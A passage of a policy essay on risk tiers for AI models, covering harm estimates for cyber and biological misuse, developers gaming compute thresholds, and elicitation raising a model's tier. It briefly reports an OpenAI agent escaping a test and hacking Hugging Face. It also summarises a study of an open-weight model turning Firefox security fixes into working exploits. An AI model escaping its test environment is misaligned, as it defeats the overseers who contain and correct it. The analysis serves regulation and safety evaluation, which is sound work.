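*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert meeting held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative to work towards a standard for tiers based on expected harm. In its illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Each tier would have its own safeguards. Developers would assign a model to a tier before training, based on forecasts of its abilities, and reassess it during training, before release and whenever the threats changed.

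The Oxford memo proposes that developers use quantitative estimates where they can. It considers cyberattacks a good candidate because companies already report many incidents. Where numbers are impossible, developers would describe representative scenarios and base the tiers on how much of each scenario could come true. They would use capability thresholds only if scenarios failed too. This order is sensible, but it gives up the common unit, so nobody can tell whether the third tier for damage to public debate is as serious as the third tier for hacking.

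To allow for errors, Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers that put borderline models in the higher tier. The buffers would be larger where measurement is worse and where the potential harm is greater.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, concentrates on the top of the risk scale. It recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds, set low enough to leave a margin for error. For models with published weights, for example, it suggests a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. It also distinguishes a detectable increase in risk from an intolerable one, because a company that faced a ban for finding any increase would have a reason not to look for one.

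The two proposals differ on safeguards. The Oxford memo by Caputo and colleagues describes a risk budget, under which a developer could choose any safeguards that bring the model down to an acceptable tier. Raman and colleagues at Berkeley would ignore safeguards when applying some thresholds, because users can get around them or remove them by fine-tuning. Caputo and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that a very capable model may belong in an unacceptable tier despite its safeguards if attackers can defeat them. Ignoring safeguards is clearly safer for models with published weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers has a better case for having its safeguards counted, provided it can show how often they fail.

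### A quantitative model of ransomware

The most detailed public attempt to calculate such risks concerns cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack using the six-step method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). In one of these attacks, criminals break into a small company through a flaw in its public-facing software, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

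The model has four inputs: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Multiplying them gives the expected annual loss. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as getting in, running the attackers' software and spreading through the network. The researchers first used police statistics, security companies' reports and past cases to estimate every input for a world without useful AI.

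They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the inputs would change if criminals had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. For each input and task, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then answered again. A computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. The results form a distribution of possible losses.

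The experts expected AI at the level of late 2025 to increase losses from this type of attack, and an AI that could solve every benchmark task to increase them much more. Their estimates differed far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. One expert gave an estimate that was only a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

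Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for one type of attack, so the researchers used a language model to simulate five invented experts for the other eight. Across all nine types, AI at the 2025 level increased the expected loss in seven and reduced it in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which by itself lowered the average. For the one type that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

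Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The work is more useful for finding where experts disagree. If two people agree on the chance of success but differ tenfold on the number of attackers, they know that better data on attackers would help most.

### Dollars for cyberattacks, but no figure for biological weapons

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply a similar formula to a whole model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and calculate that such a model would add about $68 billion if anyone could buy access to it.

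The 90% range for the starting figure is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm scales with that figure, so it could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Errors in the other inputs, most of which are the researchers' own assumptions, could widen this range. Even $14 billion is well above the researchers' reference point of $1 billion, which comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. The comparison is loose because the law's figure is for a single incident, while 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. If that help completely offset the added harm from common crimes, about $18 billion would remain.

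The estimate depends on how the developer releases the model. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, vetting and other controls would have to cut exposure to

1 ÷ 68 ≈ 1.5%

of what it would be with public access. Nobody has shown that a real vetting scheme achieves this. But the calculation does what a capability threshold usually can't, which is to give the safeguards a target.

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a figure for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks have been so rare that there are no useful records of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate each stage of an attack, but nobody can check the estimates against events.

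The effect of AI help also depends on which stage it improves. Suppose an amateur's plan is sound half the time, and the chance of completing all the physical work afterwards is 0.01%. A model that makes every plan sound raises the overall chance from 0.005% to 0.01%. After that, better planning advice adds nothing, and the overall chance rises only if AI helps with the laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues find that models already do very well on tests of planning, while the evidence on later stages is thin. They warn that laboratory automation is weakening the physical barriers.

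*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that the increase differs between attackers. A lone amateur may gain a lot of information but still lack the skill to use it, while a well-organised group can act on the same information. The review advises against comparing existing estimates of uplift directly, because some come from written tests and others from laboratory work. A developer that applied one study's estimated chance of success to every attacker could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

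### A worked example with uncertain inputs

Suppose, purely hypothetically, that there are five attempts a year, that the example model raises the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.05%, and that each success kills 10,000 people. The extra expected deaths are

5 × (0.0005 − 0.0001) × 10,000 = 20 a year.

Suppose that the number of attempts, the increase in the chance of success and the deaths per attack could each be about 3.2 times higher or lower than these values, a tenfold range for each. The estimate is then 0.6 deaths a year if all three are at the bottom of their ranges and 632 if all three are at the top. That is a thousandfold range, or three SIL bands, the distance from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

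The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, since an overestimate of one input will often offset an underestimate of another. If each tenfold range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the answer is

10^√3 ≈ 54-fold,

or from about 3 to 147 deaths a year. This is how a simulation like Murray and colleagues' can give a narrower range than simply multiplying the worst cases. But independence is a strong assumption. A model that makes attacks easier may also attract more attackers, and an expert who is too pessimistic about one input may be too pessimistic about all of them. The true range is then closer to a thousandfold.

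An optimistic developer can choose a defensible value near the bottom of each range, report 0.6 deaths instead of 20, and get a low grade without lying.

### Whether such an uncertain grade is usable

A wide range of estimates matters less when they are far from the limit. The hypothetical model causes 0.002 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 500 years. The figure falls to 0.0002 if the number of attempts and the increase in success are both at the bottom of their ranges. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which a 0.0001 chance a year of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable. Even the lower figure exceeds that limit, and the model's attacks kill ten times as many people. A regulator might reasonably set a different limit for a technology that people use worldwide, but it wouldn't need a precise estimate to see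 that the model should have strong safeguards.

Expected deaths can also leave out the extra weight that regulators give to large accidents. One attack that kills 10,000 people counts the same as ten attacks that kill 1,000 each. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule that does add this weight, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

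Near a boundary, a model's tier can depend on which statistic is compared with the threshold. Suppose that the top tier starts at 100 deaths a year. With independent errors, the central estimate is 20 and the average, pulled up by the high possibilities, is about 42. The model would reach the top tier only if the test used the upper end of the 90% range, which is 147. Raman and colleagues mention both the average and the upper end as possible tests, and say that if the range overlaps the limit, more work should be done with a larger sample. More volunteers could narrow the estimate of how much a model helps, but not the estimate of how many terrorists there are.

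Conservative rounding also reduces the savings from grading. Suppose a regulator has four tiers, each covering a tenfold range of harm, with assurance costs of 1, 3, 10 and 30 units. Of 100 models, 70 belong in the lowest tier, 20 in the next, 8 in the third and 2 in the highest.

| How the regulator grades | Total cost | Saving compared with the top tier for all |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 270 | 91% |
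| One tier too high | 710 | 76% |
| Two tiers too high | 1,600 | 47% |
| Three tiers too high | 3,000 | None |

Rounding up to the top of the 90% range multiplies an estimate by about seven, which raises a model by at most one tier. Rounding up to the extreme multiplies it by 32, which raises the model by one or two tiers. On these figures, a cautious regulator keeps at least about half the savings. This result depends on most models being fairly harmless. If the regulator grades only the 15 most capable models, nearly all of them may round up to the top tier, in which case the calculation would make little difference.

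A harm estimate can separate models whose risks differ by several powers of ten and show which safeguards would matter most. It is too imprecise to justify placing a model close to a tier boundary in the lower tier.

### The example model under five schemes

The table shows the example model's grades, with the hospital assistant as the named deployment. The capability grade assumes that tests can't rule out significant help for amateurs making known weapons. The harm grade uses the hypothetical inputs above and the same four tiers, starting at 0, 1, 10 and 100 deaths a year. Only the hazard analysis covers the patients, and the number of people who might attempt an attack is included only in the harm estimate.

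| Scheme | Grade | What the grader needs to know | When it can be applied | Levels | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard in the hospital (IEC 62304) | Class C | What happens after bad advice, and what else could prevent harm | Once the supplier has defined the product | 3 | Misuse, and every other product built on the model |
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Systemic-risk model, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | Training compute, or evidence of equivalent capabilities or impact | Before training, if the developer can predict its compute | 2 | High-risk uses by other companies |
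| Compute alone | Above 10^25 FLOP, below 10^26 | Number of training operations | Before training | Usually 2 | The kind of ability, better training methods and all uses |
| Capability (OpenAI's framework) | High | Test results, and expert judgement of what they mean | Once there is a model to test | 3, counting models below High | The number of attackers, and harms outside the tracked categories |
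| Estimated harm | Third of four tiers, but possibly any of them | Attempts, success with and without the model, deaths per success, and release conditions | Roughly before training, better after tests, and again when threats change | As many as the regulator chooses | Scenarios nobody has modelled, and harms nobody can count |

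## Bunching and gaming below thresholds

The developer of the example model can influence most of the numbers that determine its grade. It chooses the training compute, runs the tests for dangerous abilities and supplies many of the inputs to any estimate of harm. If a slightly lower number brings much lighter duties, the developer has a reason to aim for it. Economists have measured this kind of response among employers, carmakers and banks, and their methods could work for AI models.

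### Notches and excess mass

*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes kinks from notches. At a kink, the rate changes. If a government taxes income above $50,000 more heavily, for example, someone who earns one dollar over that pays a few extra cents. At a notch, the total burden jumps. The EU's compute threshold is a notch because the provider of a model trained with 1.01×10^25 FLOP normally has all the upper tier's duties, while the provider of one trained with 0.99×10^25 FLOP normally has none of them.

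Suppose, hypothetically, that each tenfold increase in training compute makes a model worth $100 million more to its developer, and that complying with the upper tier costs $20 million. Ignore the money a developer saves by using fewer chips. A developer that would otherwise train with C FLOP gains 100 × log(C ÷ 10^25) million dollars by crossing the line, using logarithms to base 10. It stops just below if this is less than 20, which means

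C < 10^25 × 10^(20/100) ≈ 1.6×10^25 FLOP.

Every developer that would have used between 1 and 1.6 times the threshold therefore stays under it. The developer of the example model would still cross, because using 3.6×10^25 FLOP instead of 10^25 makes its model worth about $56 million more. If a tenfold increase in compute were worth $1 billion, as it might be to a leading company, only developers that would have used up to 5% more than the threshold would stay under it. Smaller companies are therefore more likely to bunch below the threshold than the largest ones.

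To measure bunching, economists count the cases in narrow bands on both sides of a threshold. They also estimate a counterfactual distribution, which is how the cases would have been spread without the threshold, usually by fitting a smooth curve to cases farther away. The excess mass is the number of cases just below the line beyond what the curve predicts. A notch should also leave a gap just above the line. If 100 developers would have spread their models evenly over each tenfold range, the hypothetical costs above would produce this pattern:

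| Training compute (FLOP) | Models without the threshold | Models with it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3×10^24 to 7.9×10^24 | 10 | 10 |
| 7.9×10^24 to 10^25 | 10 | 30 |
| 10^25 to 1.26×10^25 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.26×10^25 to 1.58×10^25 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.58×10^25 to 2×10^25 | 10 | 10 |

The excess mass is 20 models. Real data are messier because developers differ and measurement errors blur the edges of the cluster. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) also shows that the amount of bunching alone isn't enough to measure how strongly people respond to a tax. A big cluster could mean that people changed their behavior a lot, or that many of them would have been close to the line anyway. To tell which, researchers have to make an assumption about the distribution they can't observe.

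### Employers, cars and banks

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. A firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and send the labour ministry detailed reports on its staff, among other duties. The number of firms fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Firms also tended to stay at 49. About 12% of them had exactly 49 employees two years in a row, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

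Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, a firm's total cost jumps by only about a fifth of one worker's annual pay at the 50th employee, then rises with each further worker. That was enough to stop some firms at 49 employees when they would otherwise have grown into the fifties. Because these firms were relatively productive, keeping them small reduced the country's output as well as the number of firms that had to comply.

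Some firms that report 49 employees may have more. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* found a peak at 49 in the sizes that employers declare to the tax authorities, but not in sizes reconstructed from the social security records of individual workers. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* explains that the legal headcount is hard to calculate and not public, and that misreporting it seems to cost firms little. However, Garicano and colleagues found a jump, though a less clear one, in a second set of employment records. If AI developers' declared compute clustered below 10^25 FLOP, a regulator would similarly need to determine whether they had trained smaller models or under-reported their compute.

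Japan's government let heavier cars use more fuel, and the limit changed in steps, so a carmaker could meet an easier standard by adding a little weight. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) estimated that carmakers had made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier for this reason, by 110 kilograms on average. With the extra weight, those cars burned more fuel and were more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee put the loss at roughly $1 billion a year.

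The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposes extra rules on American banks above certain sizes. For example, it required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run annual stress tests. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, inferred the rules' cost from distortions in the distribution of bank sizes. In an earlier presentation of this work, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) put the cost for a bank with $50 billion in assets at about $4.2 million a year, or 0.52% of its profits. This is substantial, but much less than most surveys of banks suggest. A regulator could use the same method to check AI companies' complaints about compliance costs, if there were enough models to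 count.

A company can also avoid a threshold's requirements by working through another company that falls below it. Dodd-Frank's Durbin Amendment limits the debit card fees that banks with more than $10 billion in assets can earn. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) describes how financial technology companies keep the higher fees by partnering with banks below that threshold. It also notes that Congress did not index the threshold, and that the limit now covers about 130 institutions, up from about 80.

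### The 737 MAX: a grade that rested on the pilots

Integrity levels don't depend on a single number that a company can stay under, but an engineer can lower the level by making favourable assumptions about what happens after a failure. The best-documented case is MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. It activated wrongly before two crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019.

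The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it using existing procedures. It tested this assumption in a simulator, but without the faulty sensor reading behind such an activation. In the accidents, the faulty reading also set off several warnings, which made the problem harder to recognise.

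The classification mattered because MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the FAA doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. According to Indonesia's final report on the first crash, the "major" classification meant Boeing did not have to analyze as rigorously how such failures could arise. Boeing later increased the maximum tail movement in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the classification. An international panel convened by the FAA found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

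A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, even though one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic. The committee also published minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training.

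This doesn't prove that Boeing chose the major classification to save money. The Indonesian investigators found that its assumptions about pilots were wrong but consistent with industry guidance at the time. But Boeing tested those assumptions itself and benefited if they were true. The supplier of the hospital assistant is in a similar position when it argues for a lower software class on the grounds that nurses will notice bad advice.

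### A documented gap in California's wording

The clearest public case in AI concerns the wording of SB 53, California's AI safety law. After an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, California concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. For instance, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

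Nothing suggests that OpenAI designed its model or its test to escape the law. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The case shows that a serious incident can fall outside a threshold without anyone trying to avoid the threshold.

Developers have more control over the wording of their own frameworks. As described earlier, Anthropic narrowed its security standard and its definition of faster research shortly before applying them. It published its reasons, which may be good, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is clarifying a requirement or avoiding it.

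### Predicted routes for AI developers

The other routes are mostly hypothetical. Developers already use many of these techniques for ordinary commercial reasons, but there is no well-documented case of a developer using them to stay below a legal compute threshold.

Accounting is probably the easiest. The count for one small model can be anywhere from 6×10^24 to 5×10^25 FLOP, as the earlier example showed, depending on whether it includes synthetic data and the model that wrote it. Rules meant to make reporting practical also leave some room. Erben and colleagues suggest averaging the count from the model's size and the count from the hardware by multiplying them and taking the square root. If the two counts are 0.8×10^25 and 1.2×10^25, the result is

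√(0.8 × 1.2) × 10^25 ≈ 0.98×10^25 FLOP,

which is just under the EU threshold. They would also let developers leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if these add up to less than 20% of the total, although a regulator could demand the details. A developer close to the line would have a reason to describe as much work as possible as minor.

Distillation and other ways of reusing a model can save much more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to about ten. A developer that would need 5×10^25 FLOP to train a model from scratch might need 5×10^24 instead. They also estimate that enlarging a partly trained model uses 20% to 76% less compute than starting again with a bigger one. With a 76% reduction, a model that would otherwise need 2×10^25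 FLOP would need 4.8×10^24.

A developer can also train a model less and let it compute for longer before each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. A model with the example model's abilities could then need only 3.6×10^23 FLOP of training, far below the EU threshold.

This would take a lot of computing for a popular product. The example model uses about 8×10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If the smaller model used 100 times as many, the extra computing would exceed all the training compute saved after about 450 million answers. The travel company might reach that number in a year or two, but someone who wanted a few thousand very good answers about hacking would need little extra computing. This route therefore adds the least computing for specialised uses, which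 may include some of the most dangerous ones.

Building on another firm's model resembles financial technology companies' partnerships with small banks. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't escape the strictest duties by training models in a small subsidiary. But it could buy models from an independent developer with revenue below $500 million. In the EU, a company can fine-tune another company's model without becoming its provider if the fine-tuning uses no more than a third of the original training compute.

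Capability thresholds give developers a reason to test weakly, because less thorough testing costs less and may also lead to a lower grade. Some frameworks reduce this incentive by requiring stronger safeguards when the developer can't rule out a dangerous ability. This works if weak tests give inconclusive results, but not if they give falsely reassuring ones. Weak testing is also harder to detect than false accounting, because the training records can be accurate.

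### Looking for bunching around 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

No published study seems to have measured bunching among AI models at either threshold. One problem is that there are few models to study. Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and none known to be above 10^26. If those 20 were spread evenly over the tenfold range, a band like those in the table would contain two models, and the hypothetical notch would add four to the band below the line. A few developers' decisions could produce the same pattern by coincidence.

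Bunching should become easier to detect as the number of models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with central estimates of 165 above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. That leaves 84 models between the two thresholds, or about eight in each band. The hypothetical notch would then add about 17 models to the band just below 10^25, an excess that a researcher with accurate data would probably notice.

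But the data are inaccurate. Most developers keep their training compute secret, and Anthropic says that outsiders have usually overestimated its figures. The two standard counting methods also differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average in the models that Erben and colleagues examined. Each band spans a factor of only 1.26, so errors of that size would spread a cluster across several bands. Epoch AI says that public lists are more likely to omit models trained with less compute. These would tend to be models below the threshold, so real bunching might not show.

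### Telling efficiency from avoidance

A model may fall below a threshold because its developer has better methods. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold, many of them well below it. This doesn't look much like avoidance, because a company trying to avoid the threshold would lose the least by training to just below it.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company thinks its training is more efficient than its rivals'. Its support for regulation is weak evidence of good intentions, since a rich company can afford compliance better than a start-up. That advantage would explain why Anthropic wants the lower threshold, but not why its models are below the higher one.

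With good data, the two explanations would produce different patterns. Better methods would shift the whole distribution towards lower compute, while avoidance would leave a gap just above the threshold and a cluster just below it. In practice the two can mix because, as Erben and colleagues point out, a threshold itself encourages research into efficient training. They worry that it may also discourage useful techniques with high counted compute. For example, merging two separately trained models could double the counted compute without doubling the ability.

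A developer's motive for staying below a threshold may not matter much for safety. If two models can do the same damage, one shouldn't get lighter safeguards because its developer found a clever training method rather than dodged a rule. Motive matters more for setting penalties and choosing a remedy. An anti-avoidance rule based on intent would not cover a developer who stayed below the threshold by training efficiently.

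### Remedies

Using several criteria makes a rule harder to avoid only if meeting any one of them is enough for a model to be covered. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and the training cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour and the example model's efficiency, a run of that size costs about $139 million. If the price fell below about $1.44, the same run would not have been covered. The EU's scheme is harder to avoid because the Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold.

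Designation makes it less attractive to stop at 0.99×10^25 FLOP, since the developer can't be sure of staying in the lower tier. However, the Commission has to learn about the model and gather evidence before designating it, and a developer below the line doesn't have to notify the Commission. A short registration form for every model above, say, 10^24 FLOP would provide much of the missing information with little burden.

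Graduated duties make each notch smaller. If a regulator split the hypothetical $20 million into four steps of $5 million, each at a different threshold, a developer would stay below a threshold only if it would otherwise have exceeded it by 12% or less. Roughly as many developers might bunch in total, but each would avoid only a quarter of the duties. The regulator would have to put cheap, informative duties, such as registration and basic tests, first. A continuous scale would remove the clusters, but Ito and Sallee's theory implies that developers would still have some incentive to distort their compute wherever the requirement depended on it.

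Anti-avoidance rules can adjust the training compute that a developer declares. Pistillo and Villalobos propose raising the figure to account for techniques that save compute, by up to ten times for reused models. A distilled model with 2×10^24 FLOP of its own training could then count as 2×10^25. Because the tenfold saving is an upper estimate, the rule would put some weak models in the upper tier.

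An early draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute in 2024. This would have caught distilled and efficient models that fell below the compute threshold. But it would have made it harder for developers to tell before training whether the law applied, and the main advantage of a compute threshold is that they can.

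Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This would flag honest, efficient developers as well as dishonest ones, but inspecting the training records should distinguish them. French researchers found the under-reporting by making a similar comparison with independent records.

Outside auditors could make those records more reliable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log what all their chips are doing, publish the totals and have a third party verify them. The proposal is meant to check whether companies are slowing down, but the same logs would show how much compute went into a model. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could misclassify work or move it to somebody else's computers, and estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. That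 would be accurate enough to catch a developer that trained with 1.6 times the threshold and reported less, but not one that was 5% over.

Audited compute records don't show whether tests were weak or assumptions optimistic, so a regulator also needs independent testing of the model. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as an attempt to let companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims, and say that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The MCAS case suggests that reviewers should choose some of the test scenarios themselves, because an outsider who only repeated Boeing's simulator test would also have left out the faulty sensor.

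## How better elicitation changes a released model's tier

Even an honest, independent test measures only what people can get a model to do at the time. Users may later find ways to make the same weights do more, so a tier that was right at release can become too low.

### Getting more from fixed weights

Several elicitation methods do not change the model's weights. A user can write a better prompt, for instance by including a few solved examples. A company can give the model tools, such as a search engine, or build agent software that splits a long task into steps and returns error messages to the model. Users can also let the model reason for longer or have it try the same task many times.

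Repeated attempts can make a rare success likely. If the example model completes a hacking task in 3% of attempts, it has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user also has to recognise the attempt that worked. This is fairly easy in hacking, where an attack either succeeds or fails within minutes. It is much harder for a plan to make a pathogen, which someone would have to test in a laboratory. The same number of attempts may therefore raise a model's grade for hacking more than for biology.

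### Compute-equivalent gain

A five-point improvement on a mathematics test and a five-point improvement on a hacking test may represent very different gains in ability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

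1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach the second score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, GPT-3.5 with agent software called LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues used common estimates of 2×10^24 FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2×10^25 for GPT-4, so the software improved the score by more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. On those estimates, GPT-3.5 is below the EU's compute threshold and GPT-4 is above it, and adding LATS does not increase the compute that the law counts.

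Most of the techniques in the study had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. These are the results for several that leave the original model's weights alone:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
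| Agent software (LATS) | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

The full range was much wider. Training a model on human feedback, which changes the weights, produced a gain of more than 3,900 in following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and weren't highly confident in any single estimate. The gains also tend to be narrow, while extra training compute usually helps with many tasks, so a gain of 10 in programming may not improve performance in virology at all.

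These figures come from very old models and don't carry over directly to new ones. Developers now train models to reason step by step, so released models already include much of that gain. But users can still pay for more reasoning, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate can usually replace about 99% of the training compute, equivalent to a gain of about 100 times.

Other recent evidence is harder to convert into this unit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 leading systems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that scaffolding, the software around a model, was still a key factor in improving what the best systems could do.

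Scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, can vary widely with the set-up. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, run with the same agent software throughout, succeeded in 3.45% of cases when given the least information about the flaw and 17.12% when given the most. Better information isn't quite the same as better technique, but an attacker can look for both. A grader who tested only with the least information would have measured about a fifth of the higher success rate.

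### GLM-5.3 and six versions of Firefox

Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could do this. GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, and anyone can download its weights.

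Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They worked offline, used only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and gave the model up to 48 hours to build an attack. An attack succeeded if merely visiting a web page let it read a file from the visitor's computer and send that file to the attacker.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, without human help and for about $1,000 of computing each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Similar work on Google's Chrome browser cost about $100,000 and failed. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write that better prompts or a stronger model could change that result, so the failure doesn't establish an upper limit on what GLM-5.3 can do.

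The six successful attacks cost about $6,000 in total, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An evaluator with a budget of $20,000 might have given up and reported that the model couldn't attack Firefox. Discovering an ability can cost much more than using it, because a criminal who obtained a finished set-up could skip most of the expense.

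### The tier at release

In mid-August, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai had trained its newly announced GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks and was giving access only to selected security partners. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the only two models that beat it on ExploitBench.

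Those scores would probably have been enough for High in OpenAI's framework, but not for Critical, which requires a model to exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The Firefox study brought the evidence closer to Critical, because the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. But the study covered one browser, and the attacks on Chrome failed. I would still have graded the model High, but with much less confidence that it was far from Critical.

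Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also thought the model belonged in a restricted class. They compared its ability to build complete attacks with Claude Mythos Preview's, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but a US government centre had separately assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. By then the weights had been public for about a month.

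With a different threshold, the grade could depend on which test the grader used. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the EU's Code of Practice, has a tier for models that can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. In October, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A grader with only that result could put the model below METR's tier. The Firefox study suggests that the model belongs in the tier, since an expert would very likely need more than eight hours for the kind of attack in that study. Neither result is conclusive, because Irregular's scenarios may be harder than METR's eight-hour tasks, and the Firefox study's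 result is success against six versions, not a success rate per attempt.

No grader could have run this exact study in August, because the six Firefox versions and their fixes didn't exist yet. Someone could have tried the same idea on the versions available then, but only if they had thought of it.

### Margins, retesting and forecasts

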